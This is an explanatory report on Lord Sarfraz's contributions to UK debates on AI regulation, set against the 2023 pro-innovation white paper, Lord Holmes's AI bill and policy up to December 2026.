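# Lord Sarfraz on UK AI regulation and the pro-innovation approach

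## Lord Sarfraz and the 2023 white paper on AI

Aamer Sarfraz, Lord Sarfraz, is a technology investor and a Conservative member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. Prime Minister Boris Johnson nominated him for a life peerage, and he took his seat in September 2020. In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, a formal statement of policy, on regulating artificial intelligence. Under what the government called a "pro-innovation" approach, existing regulators would apply five common principles to AI, and there would be no new AI law at first. British debate about AI rules has centred on that choice ever since, under both Conservative and Labour governments.

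Lord Sarfraz describes himself on his website as a venture partner at the venture capital firm Draper Associates and an adviser to two listed companies, C3.ai (AI software for businesses) and DigitalOcean (cloud computing). He previously worked for the investment firms 3i and Electrum. The biography he supplied for the OECD's *Lord Aamer Sarfraz* page puts venture capital in his "earlier career", so it is unclear how much of this work he still does. According to the UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* page, he sat on the Lords Science and Technology Committee from 28 January 2021 to 28 April 2022. He joined the AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 30 March 2023, the day after the white paper came out, and left on 23 November that year. He also served on the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, which draws members from both Houses, from 12 June 2023 to 30 May 2024 and again from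 5 September 2024 to 27 January 2026. These posts indicate what he had the chance to hear about AI, but they are only weak evidence of what he thinks, since committees report collectively.

### What a peer can do about it

A peer outside government has several ways to press a view, and ministers can disregard nearly all of them.

The gentlest is the debate on a motion to "take note". A peer moves that the House takes note of a subject, others speak, a minister replies, and the House makes no decision. The House of Lords Library prepared a briefing for one such debate on 24 July 2023, when Lord Ravensdale, a crossbencher (a peer with no party), asked the House to take note of advanced AI, its risks and the possible approaches to regulating it. Peers debate committee reports in the same way. Parallel Parliament (2024), a site that republishes the official record, shows that on 19 April 2024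 Lord Lisvane moved that the House take note of the report on AI in weapon systems. He had chaired the committee that produced it, and Lord Sarfraz had been a member.

Oral questions are quicker. A minister has to answer in the chamber and then take follow-ups from other peers, which can be uncomfortable but commits the government only to what the minister says. A private member's bill goes further because it would change the law. Lord Holmes, another Conservative, has used one to propose a central AI authority. Such a bill must also pass the Commons, where the government controls most of the debating time, so it seldom becomes law without ministers' support.

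Select committees carry more weight because they take evidence and publish detailed recommendations. The government is expected to reply within two months, but it need not agree and sometimes replies late. In *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*, Rijo (2026) explained that this period began for the Joint Committee on Human Rights when it called for an AI law in September 2026. The reply was due on 14 November. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) dates the reply to 20 November, but Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, includes a complaint that none had come.

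Peers have most leverage when they amend a government bill, because the Commons must then accept the change, reject it or propose an alternative. As long as ministers introduce no AI bill, peers who want AI rules have to rely on weaker methods or propose AI amendments to bills on other subjects.

### What the government proposed in March 2023

Michelle Donelan, then the science and technology secretary, presented the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* to Parliament on 29 March 2023. The paper started from companies' complaint that they struggled to work out which existing laws applied to AI. These included data protection, equality, consumer and product safety law, as well as the rules of particular industries. Ministers gave the example of a fictional insurer that wants to set premiums by algorithm and has to comply with several of these regimes at once, with little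 help in fitting them together.

Their remedy was a set of five principles for all regulators to share:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work securely and reliably throughout their life, and the people responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** The people concerned should be able to learn how, when and why an organisation is using an AI system, and to understand its decisions to a degree that fits the risk.
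- **Fairness.** Systems should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance.** Someone should oversee the supply and use of each system, with clear lines of responsibility from development onwards.
- **Contestability and redress.** Where appropriate, people should be able to contest an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

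The fifth principle, contestability and redress, is weaker than it looks. Ministers said their initial approach would create no new rights or routes to redress, so if an algorithm wrongly refused someone a loan, that person would have to rely on existing law.

Existing regulators were to put the principles into practice. The UK government's press release, *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, lists the Health and Safety Executive, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Competition and Markets Authority as examples. Each regulator would issue guidance on what the principles meant in its own field, jointly with others where a case crossed boundaries. In the white paper's example of a recruitment company that uses AI to shortlist candidates, the equality and data protection regulators work with the inspectorate for employment agencies. Their joint guidance could cover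 checks for bias and ways for applicants to challenge a result.

The government wanted regulators to look at how people use AI, and declined to label whole technologies or industries as high-risk. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one used in medical diagnosis. Even in critical infrastructure, software that spots superficial scratches on machinery poses little danger. Ministers argued that a new regulator for all AI would cause confusion and probably clash with existing expert bodies. When the government previewed these ideas in 2022, it contrasted them with the European Union's AI Act, which it described as making a central body responsible for regulating AI.

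Some risks, though, fall between regulators or outside all of their remits. The UK government accepted this and proposed a set of "central functions", which it would run itself at first and might later hand to an independent body. Officials would monitor whether the framework was working, help regulators apply the principles consistently, and keep a register of AI risks across the whole economy, including unlikely but catastrophic ones. They would also look out for new developments, educate businesses and the public, and try to keep British rules compatible with those of other countries. In a "sandbox", several regulators would work together to help companies get new products to market. The central team would not become a regulator itself, but where a serious risk had no regulator, it would identify ways to close the gap, such as widening an existing body's remit.

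Ministers decided against legislating at once, arguing that rigid duties could hold back innovation and slow the government's response to changes in the technology. In a review of regulation for the government, Sir Patrick Vallance had warned against rushed attempts to regulate AI. Ministers also wanted more evidence before choosing legal measures, and thought it too soon to decide who should be liable when a system passes through several companies. Industry strongly favoured starting without new law.

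At least on paper, the government was postponing a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. It expected to introduce the duty after a first period, "when parliamentary time allows". This modest duty would have required a regulator to show that it had taken each principle into account, but the regulator could still have concluded that its sector needed no action. Ministers would drop the plan if monitoring showed that the framework worked without it.

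The case for gathering evidence first is reasonable, but this approach left the government to evaluate its own scheme. Some regulators had also said that they lacked the legal basis to consider the principles at all, and a period of monitoring would not give them one.

### Pro-innovation, sector-based and light-touch

People often use these three labels for the British approach as if they meant the same thing. They answer different questions.

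The UK government defined "pro-innovation" as "enabling rather than stifling responsible innovation", an aim that does not by itself determine how many rules there should be. Ministers argued that regulation can increase innovation, giving the example of product safety law, which they said had pushed companies towards safer products. Almost anyone in the debate could support the aim, including supporters of a strong AI law, who can argue that businesses and the public will not adopt a technology they distrust.

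Under a sector-based approach, the regulator of each field, such as finance or medicines, makes and enforces the rules for AI, instead of a single AI regulator. These rules can be strict. Software that counts as a medical device, such as diagnostic software, must meet legal product safety requirements overseen by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. In 2022 the agency published a roadmap to clarify what those requirements mean for AI.

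Light-touch regulation imposes few binding duties and relies on guidance and voluntary commitments, even when a central body is in charge. The clearest British example of a central body working this way is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most capable models, whatever sector they are used in. It is not a regulator and works by cooperation. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government offers AI companies the institute's expertise for independent evaluation of their models. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in British rules.

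By these definitions, the 2023 policy was sector-based in its enforcement and light-touch in what it added, because the new principles were not legally binding. Existing law still applied, and it was often strict and binding. For example, an employer whose AI tool discriminates can breach the Equality Act 2010. A politician's praise for the "pro-innovation approach" therefore doesn't show whether they think regulators should have more powers or whether there should be a central regulator.

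### Government policy since the white paper

In February 2024, three months after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the Sunak government replied to its consultation in a document again called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It did not introduce the duty of due regard. *Publication of UK Government's response to 2023 white paper on AI regulation*, a summary by the law firm Haynes Boone, records that ministers would keep the question under review and give regulators £10 million to build their skills. The firm had already doubted that regulators had the necessary knowledge. Ministers also examined the case for new responsibilities on developers of highly capable general-purpose AI, a notable addition because such models fit badly into a system that divides AI by sector.

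Labour won the general election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the aim but named no AI bill. More than two years later, ministers have not introduced one.

In July 2026 a new Labour administration under Andy Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had produced the white paper. The business department now has science and innovation in its title. Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* that an urgent question on the breakup put ministers under pressure to clarify their strategy and funding for AI and science. Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October the government was presenting itself as a world leader on AI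 regulation while struggling to agree how far rules should go.

The government did take one step towards legal powers that month. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The bill had not become law by the end of November.

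On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was nearing a point where it could improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office said that, in response, Britain would pursue a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for public benefit. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first, and Business Quarter found no timetable for a bill. Ten days earlier, the reply to the human rights committee had stressed the role of existing regulators, much as ministers had in 2023.

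Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was blunter on 6 December, when he rejected a new law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that he also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. He worried that Britain might legislate and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models". Officials reportedly feared that the AI Security Institute could also lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, disagreed, saying that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

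The 2023 policy has therefore largely survived, but the argument for it has changed. Donelan argued that it was too early to legislate, an objection that time and evidence could in principle resolve. Reynolds argues that Britain cannot legislate alone, and waiting does not change that unless other countries also act. His argument is also hard to reconcile with the October clause. A power for ministers to test models is different from a duty on every developer to submit to testing before release, but a company prepared to withhold its models from Britain over the duty might well do so over the power.

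## What Lord Sarfraz has said in Parliament about rules for AI

Lord Sarfraz has addressed rules for AI only twice in Parliament's published record, in a speech in February 2023 and in an amendment he co-signed that spring. Both times, he wanted the Online Safety Bill to go further than ministers had planned. He has since asked a written question about generative AI and the regional economy and made a speech praising robots, but neither dealt with regulation. He did not mention the government's "pro-innovation" approach in any of these, and his speech on AI rules came eight weeks before the white paper on it.

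### The Online Safety Bill speech

The Online Safety Bill, which became law later in 2023, required platforms to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content, and gave the job of enforcement to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The Lords held the second reading, the debate on a bill's general principles, on 1 February 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parallel Parliament's *Second Reading* (2023) records that Lord Sarfraz spoke at 21:35, late in a debate with more than sixty speakers. He declared an interest "as an investor, adviser and entrepreneur in the technology industry" and welcomed the Bill, though he found it "big, complicated and difficult to understand".

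He worried that Parliament was "regulating the past instead of thinking about the imminent threats of the future", and had two such threats in mind.

Lord Sarfraz also raised the problem of abuse in immersive virtual environments, or metaverses, where people act as well as post. He said anyone could buy a haptic glove, which simulates touch, and use it to molest a child who would not know it was happening. He described virtual brothels with child avatars and asked how the law would treat an avatar that looked like a real child: "How much of a likeness is a likeness?" He told peers that the industry "needs guidance, and it has said that it does". He also backed a plan by Lord Bethell, a fellow Conservative, for mandatory age verification. Parallel Parliament lists Lord Sarfraz as a former officer of the all-party parliamentary group on the metaverse and Web 3.0.

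The other threat was AI. He said the Bill defined user-generated content clearly but was "completely silent on machine-generated content". He asked who would be responsible if a chatbot groomed or abused a child, and suggested two candidates, the owner of the training data and the server that transmitted it. When he put the question to a chatbot, it replied that liability was "a complex issue", and he joked that AI bots were already trying to get out of it.

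The two candidates are an odd pair because he left out the company that builds the model and the company that offers the chatbot to the public, which have far more control over how it behaves. The underlying question was still a good one, but the white paper soon put off answering it.

Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, the minister, answered him by name. He said that the Bill applied to the metaverse and that companies would have to act where haptic devices let users interact. It also covered content from bots where this interacted with user-generated content, as on Twitter, but not a bot that the service itself controlled, such as one handling customer queries. Lord Parkinson did not say who would be liable for an abusive chatbot, or what guidance the industry would receive. On age verification, he said the Bill would not require any specific technology, although Ofcom might direct the riskiest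 sites to use it.

On his account, the Bill would cover a bot that a user released on a social network. His exception for bots that the service controls was large, because it apparently included chatbots that companies supplied to their own customers, which is how most people now use chatbots.

### Amendment 125

Lord Sarfraz then put his name to an amendment that would have narrowed the exception. UK Parliament lists three signatories to Amendment 125: Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher who campaigns for children's safety online, Lord Sarfraz, and Baroness Finlay of Llandaff, also a crossbencher. Machine-generated content would have counted as user-generated content in any of four cases:

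- creating or using it involved interacting with user-generated content;
- it took the form or identity of a user;
- it was illegal, or belonged to the Bill's categories of content harmful to children, or would have done so in another format;
- a user had helped to generate any part of it through a prompt or other instruction, "however minimal".

The fourth case would have gone furthest. Read literally, it covers a customer service bot's answers as soon as a customer types a question, and Lord Parkinson had given that as an example of something outside the Bill.

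Peers debated the amendment on 25 May 2023, when Lord Sarfraz was abroad on government business. Parallel Parliament's *Committee (9th Day)* (2023) records that Baroness Harding, a Conservative, moved it on Baroness Kidron's behalf and praised his speech at second reading. She said specialist police officers had told members of both Houses that offenders could already order realistic abuse images of a child they knew by uploading an ordinary photograph. The officers thought existing law did not adequately cover this. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had recently left Google, also supported the amendment. Baroness Harding called the change "very modest" and wanted the minister either to accept it or to explain, in enough detail for a future court, how the Bill already covered each part.

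These were her arguments. Lord Sarfraz's signature shows that he supported the amendment's text, which is good evidence of what he wanted the law to do, but it doesn't show that he agreed with everything said in its favour. Baroness Harding also asked whether the Bill would miss someone who produced such material at scale on a service where users did not interact with one another. The amendment might not have closed that gap, because it widened the definition of content but did not change the list of regulated services.

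Ministers had shifted their position somewhat by the summer. Church in Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2023) reports that on 6 July the Bishop of Oxford welcomed a group of amendments on AI, including several from the government, but still doubted that the Bill would keep pace with the technology. Several peers had pressed the point by then, so it is hard to credit the shift to Lord Sarfraz in particular.

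### Investment, generative AI and robots

Most of his other contributions on business and technology have been about capital and supply. Lord Sarfraz records on his website that in March 2021 he asked how founders and shareholders in private companies could turn their shares into cash. According to Parallel Parliament, he asked that December how a publicly funded semiconductor project at Newport Wafer Fab could stay "sovereign" after the plant's acquisition. In May 2022 he declared an interest in early-stage battery technologies while speaking about the car industry. The same month he called on the state-owned UK Infrastructure Bank to invest directly in companies instead of leaving this to outside fund managers. Lord Sarfraz's *Speeches in Parliament* lists critical minerals as his subject in the 2023 King's Speech debate, and the Alternative Investment Market, London's exchange for smaller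 companies, as his subject in 2024.

Lord Sarfraz returned to AI in July 2025 with a written question about the regional economic impact of generative AI, "particularly outside London and the South East". According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Vallance, who had reviewed regulation for the previous government and was now a minister, replied that London and the South East generated about 86% of UK AI revenue. He pointed to growing centres in Manchester, Cambridge and Edinburgh, and to £750 million for a supercomputer at Edinburgh. He added that researchers across the country could use public computing power remotely, and that businesses in the North and South West had the highest rates of AI adoption outside the greater South East. His answer described where the industry is and where public money is going, but did not address AI's effect on jobs, wages or output.

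His fullest statement on automation came on 11 December 2025, in a debate about Britain's population. Parallel Parliament's *The UK’s Demographic Future* (2025) records the speech, most of which is about attracting talented people without adding to the population. He proposed a "digital residency" that would let foreigners set up British companies, open bank accounts and pay tax on their UK income from abroad. He also said that robots would sooner or later pick strawberries in Kent and make cars in the West Midlands, and that much of the new investment in European and American factories was possible only because those factories were highly automated. "Robots are nice", he told the House, because they need no housing or GP appointments and "so far, they have not willingly committed any crimes". He said people would find local work maintaining, operating and renting out the machines.

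He gave no figures for these claims, and he did not discuss whether robots could replace more jobs than maintenance creates, which could easily happen. The joke about crime contrasts with his 2023 question about a chatbot that abuses a child, though factory robots and chatbots differ enough that he could hold both views. Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, replying for the government, made no commitment. She said she would reflect on his comments, "especially that robots are nice" (Parallel Parliament, *The UK’s Demographic Future*, 2025).

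AI came up again in April 2026, this time in a minister's answer to Lord Sarfraz. He had asked how much of the government's outdated technology had been repaired or retired since January. According to Parallel Parliament's *Lord Sarfraz Alert Sample*, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that the science department had suspended the relevant reporting in 2025 and had no comprehensive account, but that its trials of AI coding assistants on old systems were going extremely well.

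Outside Parliament, he spoke at the Global AI Summit in Riyadh in September 2024 about government investment in AI and the challenges of "Sovereign AI", which usually means a country's control over its own AI systems and computing power (Lord Sarfraz, 2024). The cited notice does not include his arguments.

### The debates he did not join

Lord Sarfraz did not speak in the Lords debate on advanced AI on 24 July 2023, which UK Parliament summarises in *Lords debates development of advanced artificial intelligence* (2023). He is also not on UK Parliament's published list of speakers for the second reading of Lord Holmes's AI bill on 22 March 2024. His speech on robots was his only speech between 22 July 2025 and 28 April 2026, so he did not speak in three exchanges early in 2026: the debate on AI risks on 8 January (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the debate on superintelligent AI on 29 January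 (TheyWorkForYou, *Lord Strasburger*), and Baroness Berger's question on superintelligence on 3 February (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Lord Sarfraz's silence does not show what he thinks, since peers miss debates for many reasons. The lists of his contributions also have a gap between July 2024 and July 2025, so they could be missing a brief intervention.

### His argument, step by step

Lord Sarfraz has never set out a general case on AI regulation. What he has said yields these premises:

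1. **Law falls behind technology.** "We cannot always play catch-up with technology", he said in 2023.
2. **AI can cause serious harm.** His example was a chatbot that grooms or abuses a child.
3. **It is unclear who would answer for that harm.** He asked the minister who would be responsible, and got no direct answer.
4. **New industries need guidance from the state.** He said this chiefly of immersive technology, but ended by asking how the government would provide guidance on "emerging technologies" in general.
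5. **The law should require a safeguard that works.** He applied this only to age verification: "The technology exists and it works."
6. **Automation attracts investment and creates work.** "Robotics does not kill manufacturing; it saves it", he said in 2025.

The first five premises support his approach to the Online Safety Bill, which was to extend the law to machine-generated content and tell companies what it required of them. The sixth came almost three years later, and he drew no conclusion from it about regulation. He did not say in any of these contributions that AI rules burden start-ups or put off investors, though one might expect both arguments from a technology investor. He also did not say who should regulate AI as a whole.

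The first premise gives little support by itself, because people use it to reach opposite conclusions. Later in the same debate, Lord Moylan, a Conservative critic of the Bill, cited Lord Sarfraz's remarks on the agility of the online world as a reason to doubt that the measures would work at all. In the white paper, ministers treated the speed of change as a reason to wait. Lord Sarfraz's case for a wider law depends on the second and third premises, that there is a specific harm and that it is unclear who is responsible for it.

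### Light-touch, sector-based or neither

Lord Sarfraz's words in Parliament do not support light-touch regulation. He wanted the Bill to make age verification a binding duty, but ministers would not include it in the form he wanted. Amendment 125 would have applied the Bill's legal duties to more content. His request for guidance comes closest to a light touch, but he wanted it alongside a binding law.

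They fit sector-based rules rather better. Under the amendment, Ofcom would have dealt with AI-generated content as part of its existing work on online services, without a new AI regulator. But he was seeking to amend the Online Safety Bill, which already had Ofcom as its regulator, so a supporter of a central AI authority could consistently have signed the amendment too.

Lord Sarfraz has asked the authorities to clarify the rules for the young crypto industry, as he did for immersive technology. By March 2022 he had called for the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority, the existing regulator of financial firms, to issue guidance to the industry. He has not named a regulator to do the same for AI. In July 2025 he asked the Treasury how it planned to regulate sterling-backed stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold the value of the pound, and how a new American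 law, the GENIUS Act, would affect those plans. Lord Livermore replied that the government would bring forward final legislation that year, under which firms could obtain licences to issue stablecoins.

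## Existing regulators or a central AI authority

In November 2023 Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced a private member's bill that became the main alternative in the Lords to the white paper. It would keep the existing regulators, write the five principles into law, and create an AI authority to check whether those regulators were able to regulate AI.

### What the bill would do

UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* has nine clauses. Lord Holmes explained them in turn at second reading on 22 March 2024. Parallel Parliament's *All 4 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 22nd Mar 2024* (2024) reproduces his speech.

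1. **AI authority.** The authority would look across all existing regulators, assess whether each could deal with AI, and identify gaps. It would review existing laws in the same way, including consumer protection and product safety. Lord Holmes denied wanting a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator" and said its scope would not be much bigger than that of the central unit ministers were already planning.
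2. **Principles.** The white paper's principles would become law, along with requirements for inclusive design and proportionality. SCL's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill has first reading in the House of Lords* (2023) adds that organisations using AI would have to be transparent about it and test it thoroughly.
3. **Sandboxes.** Companies could try out products on real customers under a regulator's supervision. Britain pioneered this for financial technology in 2016, and Lord Holmes said more than 50 jurisdictions had copied it.
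4. **AI responsible officers.** Under the 2025 version, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Act 2025 including establishment of the AI Authority* (2025), every company that develops, deploys or uses AI would need an officer responsible for its safe, ethical and unbiased use. Lord Holmes called this a role, which in a start-up need not take up a whole person's time.
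5. **Labelling and intellectual property.** Suppliers would label goods and services that involve AI. Developers would report to the authority any third-party data and intellectual property they used.
6. **Public engagement.** The government would have to consult the public about AI's risks and opportunities. Lord Holmes thought this was probably the most important clause.

The remaining clauses define AI broadly, allow ministers to create offences and fines, and extend the bill to the whole UK.

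Lord Holmes told peers that his bill would stop companies taking creative work without consent or payment, but it had no specific clause on payment. Lord Freyberg, a crossbencher who spoke for visual artists, welcomed the requirement for consent but said artists would have liked such a clause.

Data Protection Report's *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill* (2023) described the bill as a framework that left important matters to the Secretary of State, with varying degrees of parliamentary control. Even the authority would be set up by ministerial regulations, so peers who argued over how powerful it would be were partly guessing, and a reluctant minister could have kept it weak.

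### What became of it

Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate* shows that no peer tabled an amendment, so the Lords skipped the committee stage on 24 April 2024 and passed the bill on 10 May. This is limited evidence of support, because peers never examined the wording line by line and the government had already expressed reservations. Speaking for Labour, Lord Leong promised that a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation".

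Rishi Sunak called a general election twelve days later, and the bill fell when Parliament closed. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* lists no activity after the bill's Lords third reading. Lord Holmes reintroduced the bill on 4 March 2025, but UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists only a first reading, which involves no debate. The parliamentary session ended in spring 2026, and private members' bills do not carry over into the next one.

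### Are existing regulators best placed?

The usual argument for sector-based rules is that AI's risks depend on how it is used, so the regulators who already oversee hospitals or banks are best placed to deal with them. Baroness Stowell, a Conservative who then chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, told Lord Holmes she could not support his bill because she disagreed with the concept of an AI authority. She wanted ministers to equip and empower existing regulators instead. Lord Vaizey, another Conservative, thought the government's approach was right and praised a forum in which digital regulators already cooperate.

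Baroness Stowell and Lord Vaizey both wanted change. She wanted proper safety tests for the riskiest models, and he found the division of responsibilities between AI bodies confusing.

Lord Young of Cookham, also a Conservative, complained that he could not find a list of all the regulators and what they regulated in either the white paper or the government's later response. In education alone, he counted the department, the schools inspectorate, the exams regulator and the universities regulator, and he asked which of them was looking at AI that marks homework. He wanted Parliament to keep the authority's duty to look for gaps even if the rest of the bill failed.

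Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a crossbencher and former Lord Chief Justice, argued for consistency, saying that nineteenth-century courts had sometimes made the mistake of setting different rules for different markets. But he disliked the usual statutory regulator with its "vast empire", and was open to self-regulation under an independent body.

Baroness Kidron's reply is the hardest to answer because she accepted much of the case for a sector-based approach. She said it might well be better to deal with AI sector by sector, but that this would take an enormous amount of legislation, and that the digital bills then before Parliament ignored the risks. Regulators mostly get their powers from statute, so if those powers do not cover AI, a sector-based system needs several new laws rather than the single one Lord Holmes proposed. Ministers were not offering any.

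Lord Ranger, a Conservative, doubted that any single authority could manage the technology. According to Hansard, he warned that the proposed body would need vast resources to oversee other regulators, monitor risks across the economy and support innovation. That would be a strong objection to a body that took over other regulators' work, but it is a weaker one to a small body that checks whether they are doing it. Lord Holmes described the smaller kind, though he made his proposal less clear by also calling it a regulator.

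### Does new law deter investment?

In the July 2023 debate on advanced AI, Lord Udny-Lister, a Conservative, said it would be foolish to seek regulation that damaged Britain's competitive edge. He also urged ministers never to adopt the EU's "prescriptive and restrictive approach" (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

Baroness Moyo, an economist, supported Lord Holmes's bill but feared that the authority would treat innovation as a secondary aim and become averse to risk. She cited forecasts that AI could add more than $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and $4.4 trillion a year to profits. The forecasts do not measure how much of that value a labelling duty or a responsible officer would cost.

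On the other side, Viscount Chandos, a Labour peer, thought regulation was necessary for economic success. A representative of the drug company Merck had told a Lords committee that life sciences thrive in countries with strong regulation. But medicine is a favourable example, because companies benefit from a strict regulator whose approval doctors trust. Lord Holmes was not proposing that AI products be approved before sale.

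Lord Browne of Ladyton, also Labour, called the choice between rigour and innovation a "false dichotomy" in 2023. He argued that companies that expect rules eventually can plan with more confidence if the government signals those rules early. Lord Holmes made the related point at third reading that, without a British law, businesses looking for certainty would align with the EU's AI Act. If he is right, Britain gains less from light-touch regulation than its supporters hope, at least among companies that also sell in Europe.

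None of these peers offered any measurement of how AI rules affect investment. Lord Black of Brentwood, a Conservative who chairs the News Media Association, gave the closest thing to a test in June 2026. He told peers that the competition regulator was introducing binding requirements on Google's search business, and that Google had announced it would give publishers more control over their work worldwide. He concluded that large technology companies would not leave because of proportionate regulation. The example is useful but limited, because Google has a big British business to protect, unlike a start-up choosing where to open.

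### Do heavy rules entrench large firms?

Baroness Stowell feared that extensive rules would strengthen incumbents, because testing requirements can keep new companies out and large companies can influence the people who write the rules. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, made the same argument in 2026, saying that "scrappy upstarts", unlike incumbents, cannot afford compliance departments.

Clause 4 gave them reason to worry, because it would place a duty on every company that uses AI, from a small shop with a chatbot to the company that built the model. Lord Holmes relied on proportionality to prevent absurd results, but the bill did not specify how the principle would work in practice. Viscount Camrose, the minister, thought responsible officers could quickly become a disproportionate burden for most uses of AI.

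But having no rules can also help the largest companies. Baroness Kidron reported a warning from Geoffrey Hinton that, if governments delayed, so few owners would control the computing resources behind AI that they would set the rules. Baroness Stowell herself wanted ministers to update copyright law, because technology companies were using other people's work without permission or payment. She objected to badly designed rules, and a law that exempted small users or applied only to powerful models would meet much of her objection.

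### Is it better to wait?

Viscount Camrose told the second reading debate that every country would have to legislate once it understood the risks of the most capable systems, but that acting too soon could produce measures that were ineffective, disproportionate or quickly out of date. He wanted to see how regulators applied the principles without a legal duty to do so, and he had asked the main ones to publish their plans by 30 April 2024. He also opposed compulsory labelling because nobody had shown that the technology for it worked at scale.

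Lord Holmes had challenged the case for delay when he opened the debate, asking what anyone would know in twelve months that they did not know now about citizens' rights, consumer protection or intellectual property. He also argued that law based on principles and outcomes would not date as quickly as detailed technical rules. The Earl of Erroll, a crossbencher, similarly said that Parliament should regulate what comes out of a system, because nobody can be sure what it has learned.

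The government had a reasonable case for waiting on labelling, because the technology was immature. It had a much weaker case for delaying a statutory duty on regulators to consider principles that ministers had already written. The government also set no test for when the waiting should end.

### A rejected job applicant

Lord Holmes has repeatedly used the example of a job applicant whom an AI tool rejects before anyone has read the application. *AI Regulation Report* (Holmes, 2025) made the job seeker one of eight cases for legislation. If a retailer buys screening software and it rejects a woman's application, her position depends on what went wrong.

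| What went wrong | What she can do now | What the bill would add |
|---|---|---|
| The software marks down women or disabled people | Sue the employer in a tribunal under the Equality Act 2010. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can also investigate | An officer responsible for unbiased use |
| The software made the decision with no meaningful human involvement | Use data protection law to contest it and obtain a human review, or complain to the data protection regulator | Contestability as a statutory principle |
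| The software judges candidates badly but treats protected groups alike, and a recruiter approves its list | Usually nothing | An authority that could report the gap to ministers |
| She does not know that the retailer used AI | Very little in practice | A duty on the retailer to be transparent |

Lord Holmes overstated the problem when he told the Lords in May 2024 that people had no right of redress where no competent regulator existed. As the first two rows show, courts and tribunals can help even where no regulator can. But the rights are hard to use. To prove discrimination, the applicant needs to know how the software treated other people, and the employer and its supplier hold that information.

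Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called the existing legal duties "very patchy" in 2023 and said in 2024 that the workplace had no effective regulator. Asked about workplace surveillance, Viscount Camrose had listed several areas of law that applied, including data protection, human rights, and health and safety. His list supports both sides, because many laws apply but no single body oversees them.

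Lord Holmes's bill would not have solved the problem in the third row. He said the authority would assess regulators and laws, but did not mention it hearing complaints or overturning decisions. Ministers could have added fines through regulations, but the rejected applicant would still have had no remedy unless someone created one. The transparency duty would probably have helped her most, because she would have learned that there was something to challenge.

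### The argument in 2026

Lord Holmes brought up the job applicant again on 4 June 2026, when he asked the government about the case for a cross-sector AI bill. He was speaking in Grand Committee, where peers debate away from the main chamber (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The debate showed that the two sides had moved closer on legislation than on which institutions should regulate AI.

Lord Harper, a former Conservative cabinet minister, opposed a single AI regulator but supported a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt a set of principles. His own government had postponed a similar duty. Lord Markham, another Conservative, also thought one regulator could not cover business, health, education, defence and the media. Lord Young of Acton preferred international rules, negotiated first with the United States.

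Lord Thomas had become more willing to accept a central body. He now wanted one set of principles, "preferably with a single regulator". Using the legal profession as his example, he said lawyers have the same concerns about confidentiality, bias, copyright and automated decisions as everyone else, so the same principles could cover every sector, with adjustments for each.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the Labour government, said regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. In January ministers had written to 19 regulators asking how they would enable safe innovation with AI. The government had also taken up one part of Lord Holmes's programme, with a planned bill to create sandboxes across the economy. Lord Clement-Jones was wary even of sandboxes, because a successful trial could lead ministers to disapply a law permanently.

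Lord Harper pressed her on why Labour had dropped its earlier commitment to legislate. She answered that regulators understand their own sectors, which the Conservatives had also argued in 2023. Lord Holmes then asked what happens where no competent regulator exists. She replied that consistency is not always the most important aim, since an energy regulator, for example, also has to think about cutting carbon emissions. This is a fair defence of different rules for different sectors, but it doesn't help someone whose problem no regulator covers.

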